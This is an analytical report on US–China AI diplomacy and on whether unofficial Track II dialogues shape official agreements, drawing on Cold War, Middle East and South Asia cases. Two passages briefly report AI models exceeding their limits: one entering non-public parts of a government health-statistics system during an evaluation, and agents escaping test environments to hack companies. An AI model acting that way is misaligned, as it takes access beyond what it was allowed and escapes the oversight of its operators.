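Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. The statement included no way to check that either side kept to it.

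Official contact on AI then lapsed. President Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The next month his government declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, though China signed it. The unofficial dialogues continued and kept experts in touch, but for two years they did not get officials talking again.

### The talks of 2026

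The official talks resumed because of another summit. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The new round took four months to arrange. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

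Bessent used the meeting to propose a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. When Stanciuc (2026) described the offer the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Beijing had not said whether it would accept, but it had agreed by the end of that week. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

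Their announcements differed slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main passages from both.

| | Washington's version | Beijing's version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
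| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text didn't use it. The two presidents were now using different terms for what was presumably the same thing. Brookings and Tsinghua had begun their glossaries to address another problem, which was that Americans and Chinese meant different things by the same words.

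The difference is harmless if everyone knows what the White House means. It could matter later, because in ordinary technical usage "superintelligence" means systems far more capable than people, and no one has agreed to limit incident warnings to such systems.

### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November happened. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain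 Unclear* (2026), which added that China's public summary of the plan did not list the topics Bessent had mentioned.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no separate session on AI. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

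Either government could reasonably count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. That conversation would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, because the open questions are about definitions and procedures. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima statement, but its limits are vague. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. These are different rules. If an officer orders a swarm of 400 drones to attack an airfield and the drones choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the last rule because a person launched it. But it breaks the first if each drone's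 choice of target is a military decision.

All these versions come from one American official speaking on television. Xi did call publicly in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

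### Who thought of human control over nuclear weapons?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have contributed to the Lima statement. Its participants had agreed on the same principle by early 2024, and members such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, had good access to their governments.

But Washington already had the idea. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Kahl was in the Pentagon when it published the 2022 promise, so he may have carried the government's idea into the dialogue. The American participants who worked on ABMs in the 1960s had similarly tried to persuade the Soviet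 scientists of an argument they brought from home.

The change in Lima was Xi's acceptance of the principle, so evidence that the dialogues had influence would have to come from Beijing. An American official might have asked China to sign a pledge, and the foreign ministry might have suspected a trap, perhaps a first step towards inspections of China's much smaller arsenal. Chinese scholars who had discussed the idea with Americans for several years could then have told the ministry that signing would do no harm and would commit China to little. A note from one of them to the ministry would be good evidence that this happened, but none is public.

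The timing slightly strengthens the case that the dialogue had an effect. China suspended official arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so the two governments had fewer ways to discuss nuclear matters in the months before the Lima statement. But they were still in contact, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Xi in Beijing that August. Agreeing to the statement was also easy, since neither country had announced any plan to let a machine decide on a launch, and Biden was about to leave office and had few other chances to reach an agreement with Xi.

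The readouts from Lima did not credit any unofficial dialogue, which is normal and proves little. By contrast, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in 1962 that his own proposal for automatic seismic stations came from a Pugwash meeting. Participants in a dialogue did agree on the Lima principle before the presidents did, but the record doesn't show that their agreement reached Xi or affected his decision. The United States would have asked him for the statement anyway.

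The same problem applies to the Shenzhen understanding. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had already agreed that people should oversee AI weapons. But Pentagon policy has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, and China told the United Nations in 2021 that weapons should stay under human control. The two governments could have reached the understanding from these positions without the group's help.

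### Who thought of the incident channel?

Several unofficial groups had proposed something similar to the 2026 incident channel. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 wanted states to make emergency plans together. Kahl wanted the two governments to be able to confirm that a message on an official line was not a deepfake. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, had been promoting CATALINK, its own system for crisis communication between governments. After the Washington summit, three of its staff argued that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They may well be right, but their employer has such a system to promote.

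The channel is hard to trace to any of these proposals because a hotline is an obvious idea. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and American newspapers compared Bessent's plan to the Cold War "red telephone" before the governments had agreed to it. A Treasury official preparing for a summit could easily have thought of the idea independently.

The announced plan also lacks distinctive details that would point to a source. It does not specify which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel, or what the other side should do after a warning. These gaps matter for incidents like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached any patient's records.

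Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's computers instead. OpenAI would first have to notice and tell the American government. Someone in Washington would have to decide that the intrusion was serious enough to report, which isn't obvious if no one's records were exposed. An official in Beijing would then be told that an American company's model had broken into a government system by accident. He would have to decide, possibly within hours, whether to believe this, when American intelligence agencies also have reasons to break into such systems. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

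Participants in the Track II dialogues have worked on these problems in more detail than anything the governments have announced. The group that met in Thailand tried to write rules for investigating accidents, and Brookings and Tsinghua have both defined "loss of control". So the dialogues may help more with deciding how the channel should work than with deciding whether to have one.

Some Chinese officials, or people close to them, seem to have paid attention to the Track II talks. In early October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"). The article drew on conversations with core participants in US–China Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The person involved in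 the negotiations said time had been very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November.

The post then sets out three possible topics. Officials could agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control. They could settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. They could also place the talks in a wider international framework. The first topic is very close to the glossary work that Brookings and Tsinghua had been doing since 2025.

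This is the best public sign of contact between the dialogues and the official talks. It doesn't show that the dialogues influenced the talks, because the writer doesn't say who suggested which topic. The writer may have taken all three topics from the negotiator, or may have heard them from Track II participants and hoped that the negotiators would adopt them. If the list came from the participants, it is also weaker evidence, because they would like their work to matter.

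There is similar evidence on the American side. Bessent gave his speech of 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. In October 2025 the members of that dialogue had called for AI testing methods that would work in both countries, and Bessent told his audience that he expected the governments to compare their testing methods. He could certainly have heard the recommendation from the people who made it. But the National Committee regularly hosts speeches by officials, and testing models before release was already a standard idea in AI policy when the dialogue took it up.

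The channel would probably exist without the dialogues. An American official proposed it to the Chinese in person six days before they announced it, in response to a danger his government had noticed on its own.

### Cyberattacks and trade

That danger was mainly cyberattacks. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported on 7 September that the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed attacks. By then AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought cybersecurity was one of the more promising subjects for cooperation because both countries are vulnerable.

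This explanation fits the dates much better than one based on the dialogues. Unofficial groups had been warning about uncontrolled AI since 2023 and about autonomous cyberattacks since March 2024. Governments acted in 2026, after models had become much better at hacking. The scientists could still have helped officials understand the danger, but it would be hard to tell, because by 2026 an official could also learn about it from a security briefing, an AI company or a newspaper.

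Fear of cyberattacks doesn't fully explain cooperation, though, since it can also be a reason to compete. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

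Trade explains the form the talks took. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier in charge of trade ran the talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks. The two already met often to discuss matters including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Adding AI to their agenda required no new delegation and gave their presidents something to announce after a summit that, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), produced no major breakthroughs.

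The negotiators also kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI, avoiding the dispute that had spoiled the Geneva talks. This separation held in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. People in the dialogues may have advised officials to separate the two subjects, but anyone who had read the Geneva readouts could have reached the same conclusion.

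The move to the trade negotiators may have made it harder for ideas from the dialogues to reach the official talks. Most members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group come from foreign policy and defence, and their former colleagues work at the State Department, the Pentagon and the Chinese foreign ministry. The members would have been well placed to brief the 2024 delegations, but in 2026 they had to reach the Treasury and He Lifeng's office, where a retired general presumably has less influence. The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue, which covers AI and trade together, and the National Committee's dialogue on the digital economy have more suitable contacts.

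Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to continue exchanges through the official dialogue "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He didn't say which other channels he meant. He also said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

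### China's AI safety body

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States created after the Bletchley summit. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no power to regulate companies. One of its main purposes is to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes.

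Some of the association's founders had taken part in the dialogues, so they could have brought ideas from the meetings directly. Fu Ying, from the talks with Brookings, and Andrew Yao, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, were prominent in the association from the start, as was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI policy.

It is harder to say what they learned there. Yao and Xue had worked on AI for years and could already read Western safety research. The meetings may have taught them more about how foreign institutes worked and what a Chinese one would need to be taken seriously. The founders also formed personal relationships with people such as Yoshua Bengio, which would be useful to a body that deals mainly with foreigners. Much of what English-speaking readers know about the association comes from Scott Singer and Karson Elmgren, who are well informed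 partly because they take part in US–China meetings on AI. They have some interest in showing that such contacts produce results, although they have also been frank about the association's limited role.

China would probably have created a body like this eventually without the dialogues. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. That November, the countries with safety institutes and the European Union held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco, and China was not a member. A government that wanted a say in global AI rules had an obvious reason to set up its own institute. The dialogues more plausibly affected who ran the new body and how outward-looking it was. If Beijing had given the task to a ministry, the body might have had more authority and been less interested in talking to foreigners.

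This influence is real but modest, and the evidence for it is stronger than for the claims about Lima or the incident channel. It has had little effect on relations with Washington. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more competitive mission, so the Chinese association now has an American counterpart that is less interested in cooperation than the one its founders had in mind.

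### What the sceptics expect from talks

Some American experts doubt that even official talks can achieve much, which would leave little for unofficial talks to influence. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is one of the best-known advocates of strict controls on chip sales to China. He argues that the United States has a large lead in the computing power AI requires, that Chinese chipmakers will not close the gap soon, and that Washington should protect this lead.

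If that is right, the two governments have little to trade. Beijing has little reason to accept limits on advanced models while it is behind, since the limits could keep it there. It wants chips most, and Washington would give up its main advantage by offering them. That leaves narrow agreements, in which the governments warn each other about accidents or promise not to do things neither was planning.

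The record since 2023 fits this prediction well. The Geneva talks failed over technology restrictions, and the 2026 talks made progress only after the negotiators left chips out. The Lima statement banned something neither side intended to do. The former American officials Jay Kimmel surveyed in 2026 were similarly doubtful.

A narrow agreement can still be worth having. The 1963 hotline, a teletype link, did nothing to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, but few people considered it a waste. The former officials Chow interviewed said talks can also help Washington learn about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. China would learn about America's too, so the strength of this argument depends on which country has more to hide. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust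 could hinder even this.

The organisers of the dialogues answer that their job is to prepare ideas, not to make policy. David Edelman, of the Brookings–Tsinghua group, thinks officials are too busy to do this work themselves. The Chinese negotiator's remark about how little time there had been in September supports him. The two governments agreed on a channel within a week and left the difficult parts, which would require definitions, thresholds and procedures, for later. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Brookings was already holding a public discussion of practical steps by early October.

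This is a sensible description of what a dialogue can do, but it makes failure hard to recognise. The dialogues have recommended so many measures, from independent audits of AI models to advance notice of military exercises, that at least one will resemble almost anything the governments later agree to. A resemblance is therefore evidence of influence only if it is specific.

The next stage of the official talks may provide clearer evidence of whether the dialogues have influenced the two governments. The American glossary's threshold for an existential risk, permanent harm to 20 per cent of the world's population, is unusual, and officials would be unlikely to choose it by themselves. If the governments adopt a similar threshold for reporting incidents, or a definition of "loss of control" that follows the two teams' wording, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than anything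 from Lima or Washington. If they write their own definitions from scratch, seven years of preparation will have had less effect than the organisers hoped.

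## What do studies of many dialogues show?

Most research on Track II examines a single, usually well-known dialogue. The few researchers who have compared several found that unofficial talks prepare people for official negotiations more often than they change what governments agree to. Most of this evidence comes from wars and regional conflicts, because there have been too few dialogues on nuclear weapons or AI to compare statistically.

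### Official and unofficial mediators

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Tobias Böhmelt, 2010) was the first large statistical comparison of official and unofficial attempts by outsiders to mediate in conflicts. Official mediators, such as states and international organisations, tended to be more effective than private individuals and non-governmental organisations. Böhmelt attributes this to their greater leverage and resources. Governments, for example, can offer aid or threaten sanctions. But official and unofficial mediators working together could do better than either did alone.

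Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* estimates that combining official and unofficial mediation makes a settlement 1.2 times as likely as official mediation alone. If official mediators alone would settle 40 of 100 conflicts, adding unofficial mediation would raise that to 48. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has funded several dialogues, so it has an interest in a favorable result, but it calls this evidence weak.

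Mediators don't choose conflicts at random. If they avoid hopeless wars, mediation will look more effective than it is. Böhmelt therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for the fact that only some conflicts attract mediators. But unofficial groups may also prefer to join official efforts that are already going well, and that would be harder to correct for. His cases are also very different from the US–China talks on AI, in which the two countries are at peace and usually have no mediator.

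### Israelis and Palestinians

In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, the political scientist Esra Çuhadar (2009) looked at fewer cases in more detail, examining four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem to see what had reached the official negotiators. She distinguished between effects on the process of negotiation and effects on its outcome. A workshop affects the process if it helps a negotiator better understand the other side's water shortage, and it affects the outcome if its formula for sharing an aquifer appears in the agreement.

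The initiatives relied mainly on influential participants, and they affected the process more than the outcome. Çuhadar found only one successful transfer to an outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their transfer plans effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will to act. Elsewhere, more people or ideas often reached one side's negotiators than the other's.

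Peter Jones reaches a compatible view in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, the book with Shultz's foreword. Jones draws on earlier research and on practitioners' experience, mostly of long-running conflicts. According to Founders Pledge, he cites the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman, who thought a dialogue could prepare for official talks by training future negotiators, supplying ideas for the negotiations, and helping create a political climate in which they are possible. Kelman had been bringing together well-connected Israelis and Palestinians since the 1980s. Çuhadar's results suggest that these and similar meetings were better at preparing negotiators than at writing agreements for them.

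Çuhadar then studied a much larger group of dialogues. For *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian initiatives that took place between 1992 and 2004, and interviewed many of the organisers. The organisers shared a set of untested beliefs about when ideas from a dialogue reach politicians. They also did little planning for how to pass their ideas on, although most of their hopes for influencing policy depended on doing so.

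### The Middle East and South Asia

Dalia Dassa Kaye's 2007 RAND study compares regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. She divides their development into three stages, which can overlap. In the first, which she calls socialization, a small group of influential people learns new ideas about security. In the second, filtering, the ideas spread to a wider public through the media, parliaments, schools and citizens' groups. In the third, governments adjust their policies.

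The dialogues did best at the first stage. About 750 people, including some 200 from armed forces, took part in roughly 100 unofficial events on the Middle East during the 1990s. Few people in either region knew much about arms control before then, but by 2007 both regions had large groups who did. Kaye also found that some participants came away with a worse opinion of their adversaries.

Filtering was the weak point, especially in the Middle East, where supporting cooperation with Israel was dangerous for Arab participants and Israelis suspected that cooperative gestures would look weak. Kaye nevertheless found some traces of Track II in official policy. Its ideas influenced parts of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, and Gulf governments discussed one group's proposal for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. She found no case in either region where a dialogue led to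 a major change in military doctrine or a new arms control regime.

South Asian dialogues went somewhat further. Kaye thinks this is partly because India and Pakistan recognised each other and had diplomatic relations, while much of the Arab world refused to deal with Israel. The South Asian public also supported reconciliation more, and stronger democratic traditions made it easier for advocacy groups and local research centres to take up the dialogues' ideas.

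### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have the longest record of unofficial dialogue between nuclear rivals other than the superpowers. According to Shah's *Non-Official Dialogue between India and Pakistan*, the United States Information Service started the process that grew rapidly after 1990, and South Asia had more than forty initiatives by about 1997. One of them, the Neemrana Dialogue, relied on former officials.

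Kaye lists several official measures that participants in such dialogues had discussed first, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests, notice of military exercises near the border, and steps to reduce tension in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. This sequence is only modest evidence of influence. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1988 to give notice of missile launches. India and Pakistan promised to do the same at a summit in Lahore in February 1999, nine months after their nuclear tests, and signed an agreement in 2005. They had agreed to give notice of large exercises in April 1991, when unofficial dialogue had barely begun to grow.

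Kaye has better evidence of transfer in another case. Some Indian policymakers attended workshops where foreigners proposed ways to monitor the agreements between the two countries, and then repackaged these proposals as their own initiative. This probably made the proposals easier to accept, because many officials in the region regarded such measures as a foreign import. They had some reason to, since the Stimson Center, an American research institute, brought a "toolbox" of Cold War measures, such as hotlines, when it started work in South Asia in 1992.

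Other successes did not last. One dialogue promoted a pipeline to carry Iranian gas through Pakistan to India, and the two governments took up the idea, but India later pulled out. Kaye also thought it promising that Mahmud Ali Durrani, a Pakistani general who had taken part in several dialogues, had become ambassador to Washington. Durrani became national security adviser in 2008 but lost the job in January 2009, after he publicly confirmed that the surviving gunman from the Mumbai attacks was Pakistani.

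There was also no regular way to deliver ideas to officials. A working group convened by CSIS, a Washington think tank, simply sent its report to both governments before a round of official talks. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* proposed new arrangements for exchanging information, and the group's members hoped that their "unofficial work can be of some assistance". Intelligence services in both countries disliked measures that would make military budgets and doctrines more open.

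The agreement with the best record owes little to this wave of dialogues. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them for more than three decades, even during crises. The Stanley Center calls this the only bilateral instrument the two countries have implemented without fail.

In April 2025 an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir led to the most serious fighting between India and Pakistan in more than 50 years, according to IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute. The two armies' heads of operations spoke on their official hotline on 10 May and agreed to a ceasefire, which President Trump said the United States had mediated. Well before this fighting, the Stimson Center had acknowledged in *Stimson's South Asia Programming to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* that its work had been successful "by many yardsticks"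 but "the region has not become safer".

The fighting shows that a generation of contact between retired generals and diplomats doesn't guarantee that the two countries will avoid a crisis. It doesn't prove that the dialogues failed, since the countries might have fought more often or for longer without them. The dialogues continue, and their organisers now rehearse such crises. BASIC's *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia* (2026) draws on simulations that a British think tank ran with the help of Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley.

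### Why the effect is hard to measure

The relations that a dialogue is supposed to improve also determine whether it can take place. In Çuhadar and Dayton's list, 28 initiatives aimed at a political agreement took place between the Oslo accord of 1993 and the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and nine took place in the years of violence that followed, up to 2004. The second period was shorter, so the number per year fell by a little under half. A researcher who compared years with many dialogues to years with few would find that peace talks went better when there were more dialogues, even if the dialogues had no effect.

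This also makes it hard to learn how well dialogues work when governments are hardly speaking. Kaye found that regional tension made it harder to hold meetings and to pass on ideas from them. Tension may therefore limit unofficial talks at the times when they would be most useful.

In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. The evidence that dialogues helped depends on one witness, a former American policymaker who had worked at the Pentagon. The policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had conveyed their worries through Track II and Track 1.5 meetings, and that the worries reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their counterparts to reassure them. If so, the dialogues served for a time as a backchannel. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, later testified to the Senate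 that intelligence reports had prompted his own call. Both accounts can be true, since the meetings may have carried a real warning that the Americans would have received anyway.

Researchers who study transfer elsewhere also find it hard to track. Inclusive Peace's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023), on the wars in Yemen and Syria, is based on interviews and has an appendix on this difficulty.

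Scholars and donors have also paid most attention to dialogues that preceded a famous agreement. Founders Pledge lists Pugwash, Kelman's workshops and the private talks with Iran as dialogues that developed into official diplomacy, but warns that self-promotion makes some of these claims hard to evaluate. The Iran case supports that warning, because the American and Iranian governments began their decisive talks through Oman, years after the Stockholm meetings had stopped. Studying only dialogues that preceded agreements can't show how often dialogues help, though it may show how one could have helped.

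### What a fairer sample would need

A better study would start with a list of dialogues chosen without regard to what happened afterwards. Çuhadar and Dayton's inventory is a good model because it includes obscure initiatives as well as famous ones. But they used it mainly to describe the field, and a study of influence would need more information about each dialogue.

Process tracing needs evidence from before and after a dialogue, so the most important step would be to record the participants' opinions and their governments' positions before the first meeting. An organiser could ask each participant to write a page on the subject in advance, and could deposit these pages with the group's recommendations in an archive that stays closed for 20 years. Historians could later compare them, and the participants would keep their confidentiality for as long as it mattered.

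The study would also need a comparison group, such as dialogues that nearly happened but fell through for reasons unrelated to politics, like a host's illness or a donor's bankruptcy. If governments made just as much progress on the subjects those dialogues would have covered, the dialogues that did meet probably added little. Such cases would be rare and take years to collect, but a foundation could start by tracking both the proposals it funds and those it rejects.

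### The case for a few large successes

Founders Pledge's researchers argue for funding dialogues despite this uncertainty. John Halstead, writing about policy organisations in general, argued that most of the value of their work comes from a few very large successes. If that is also true of Track II, the quality of the best dialogues matters more than the quality of the average one. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* recommends weighing each possible result by its probability, and calls Track II neglected and highly promising.

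To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a dialogue costs $500,000 a year and runs for ten years, for a total of $5 million. It has a 1 per cent chance of producing an agreement that governments would not otherwise have reached, and that agreement would reduce the danger of war by an amount worth $2 billion. The expected benefit is 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is four times the cost. A donor who paid for 100 such dialogues would have spent the money well, even though about 99 of them could be expected to achieve nothing.

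If the chance is ten times smaller, the expected benefit is only $2 million, and the donor loses 60 cents of every dollar.

| Chance of tipping the agreement | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $40.00 |
| 1% | $20 million | $4.00 |
| 0.25% | $5 million | $1.00 |
| 0.1% | $2 million | $0.40 |

Nobody knows whether a dialogue's chance of being decisive in securing an agreement is closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and even a good study might not settle it. If a researcher followed 79 dialogues, the number on Çuhadar and Dayton's list, the probability that none would be decisive is 45 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance, and 92 per cent if each had a 0.1 per cent chance. Finding 79 failures would therefore be only about twice as likely under the lower figure, which is weak evidence for deciding whether the dialogues are a good investment.

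The value of the agreement is just as uncertain. A dialogue may only bring forward an agreement that governments would have reached anyway. If the agreement lasts 20 years and the dialogue brings it forward by two, the dialogue accounts for roughly a tenth of the agreement's value, which reduces the dialogue's expected value as much as a tenfold fall in the chance of success would. Agreements can also end early, as the Iran deal did. A dialogue can also do harm, so a full calculation would subtract the expected harm.

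The best candidate for a large success is still Pugwash's influence on the ABM Treaty, though Soviet leaders may have been ready to sign it without the scientists. Founders Pledge considers another candidate, from the historian Niall Ferguson's work on Kissinger. Kissinger was invited to Prague through Pugwash, and in 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, who had links to Czech intelligence, told him there that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger later helped Nixon bring one about. But by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and any national security adviser might have seen the opportunity. Founders Pledge sensibly does not credit Pugwash with the rapprochement.

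The argument is a good answer to anyone who would reject Track II because most dialogues fail. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because a large enough imagined benefit can justify almost any project. Founders Pledge has published research on how dialogues might work, which it says doesn't make a definitive case for them. But its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) tells donors that their money can expand "proven backchannel diplomacy initiatives", though no study has yet proved that such initiatives work.

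### What the more successful dialogues had in common

The dialogues with the best claims to influence tended to have frequent meetings, participants who could reach leaders, and at least one government that was already inclined to act.

| Dialogue | Access to leaders | Contact | Government's inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and the Study Group on ABMs | Through the Soviet Academy of Sciences | Several meetings in 1964, then regular ones | Moscow wanted an arms agreement by the time SALT began |
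| Velikhov's contacts with American scientists | Directly to Gorbachev | Frequent visits from 1983 | Gorbachev wanted arms cuts |
| Inter-Tajik Dialogue | Some participants joined the official negotiating teams | About three times a year | Both sides were under outside pressure to settle |
| Stockholm meetings with Iranians | Largely lost in 2005 | 14 meetings in just over five years | Little in Tehran after 2005 |
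| India–Pakistan dialogues | Often through retired officers and officials | Many groups since 1990 | Only in some periods |

Access to policymakers seems close to essential, and Founders Pledge advises donors not to fund dialogues that have no connection to policymaking. But an election can end that access, as one did in Iran, so a group that knows only one faction risks losing it.

Frequent contact matters because people rarely abandon a view about their country's security after one conversation. Nearly every organiser and participant Founders Pledge interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, and several thought evening drinks helped. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and were more likely to speak candidly outside them. These are the opinions of people who run and attend such meetings, but they fit Millionshchikov's gradual change of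 mind about ABMs.

A government's inclination to act is the hardest feature to interpret. It makes success more likely, but the dialogue is less likely to be the reason. If leaders are 95 per cent certain to sign an agreement, a dialogue can raise the chance by at most five percentage points. If they are firmly opposed, it will probably add nothing. A dialogue can make the most difference when leaders want some kind of agreement but disagree about which concessions are safe, as Soviet leaders did after Reykjavik. But organisers have to start before such a moment arrives, because the contacts take years to build, as they did for Velikhov and the American physicists.

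## Can an unofficial dialogue do harm?

Records from Moscow show that the Soviet government used Pugwash for propaganda, and the American Pugwash group lost influence in Washington after politicians attacked it as a communist front. AI specialists have worried more about leaks of technical secrets, but there is no public case of a leak from an AI dialogue.

### How Moscow managed its delegates

The historian Lüscher (2020) uses the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee to describe how closely the Communist Party controlled the scientists it sent abroad. The Party's leaders approved all four members of the delegation to the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Three were scientists, and the fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, watched the meeting for the KGB while serving as aide and translator to Aleksandr Topchiev, the head of the delegation.

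The delegates also travelled with written instructions, which ran to twelve pages for the second conference, in 1958. They had to call for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests. They also had to bring up Sputnik, the satellite launched the previous October, which reminded everyone how far Soviet rockets could reach. Another instruction was to maintain that civilian nuclear plants were no danger to health. (The previous September a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at a secret plant in the Urals, but that plant made plutonium for weapons.)

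At Baden in 1959, the delegates had orders to demand an immediate and permanent end to all tests and to dismiss Western objections about inspection as an excuse. These orders left little room for progress on inspection, the West's main concern, and help to explain the heated sessions that Rotblat remembered.

The Party used the conferences at home too. Within weeks of the first one, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko suggested taking advantage of the scientists' movement. That August, on the Party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement supporting their government's latest proposal, a pause in testing without inspections. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the opening speaker said they were happy to share the government's view.

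### Loyalty and candour

Topchiev had to convince the Party that he had defended its line and Westerners that he was worth talking to. When Bertrand Russell asked him about the Hungarian uprising two days after it began in October 1956, Topchiev replied that it was hard to say, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

Topchiev was bolder in 1959, when the American physicist Leo Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper arguing for a stable balance of terror. He passed it to the Party leadership with a scathing summary, in which he accused Szilard of drawing up "a cynical price list of cities". This showed his loyalty while letting the leaders read an American idea they disliked. But he advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet press, because the editors would have to attack it and that might offend a useful colleague.

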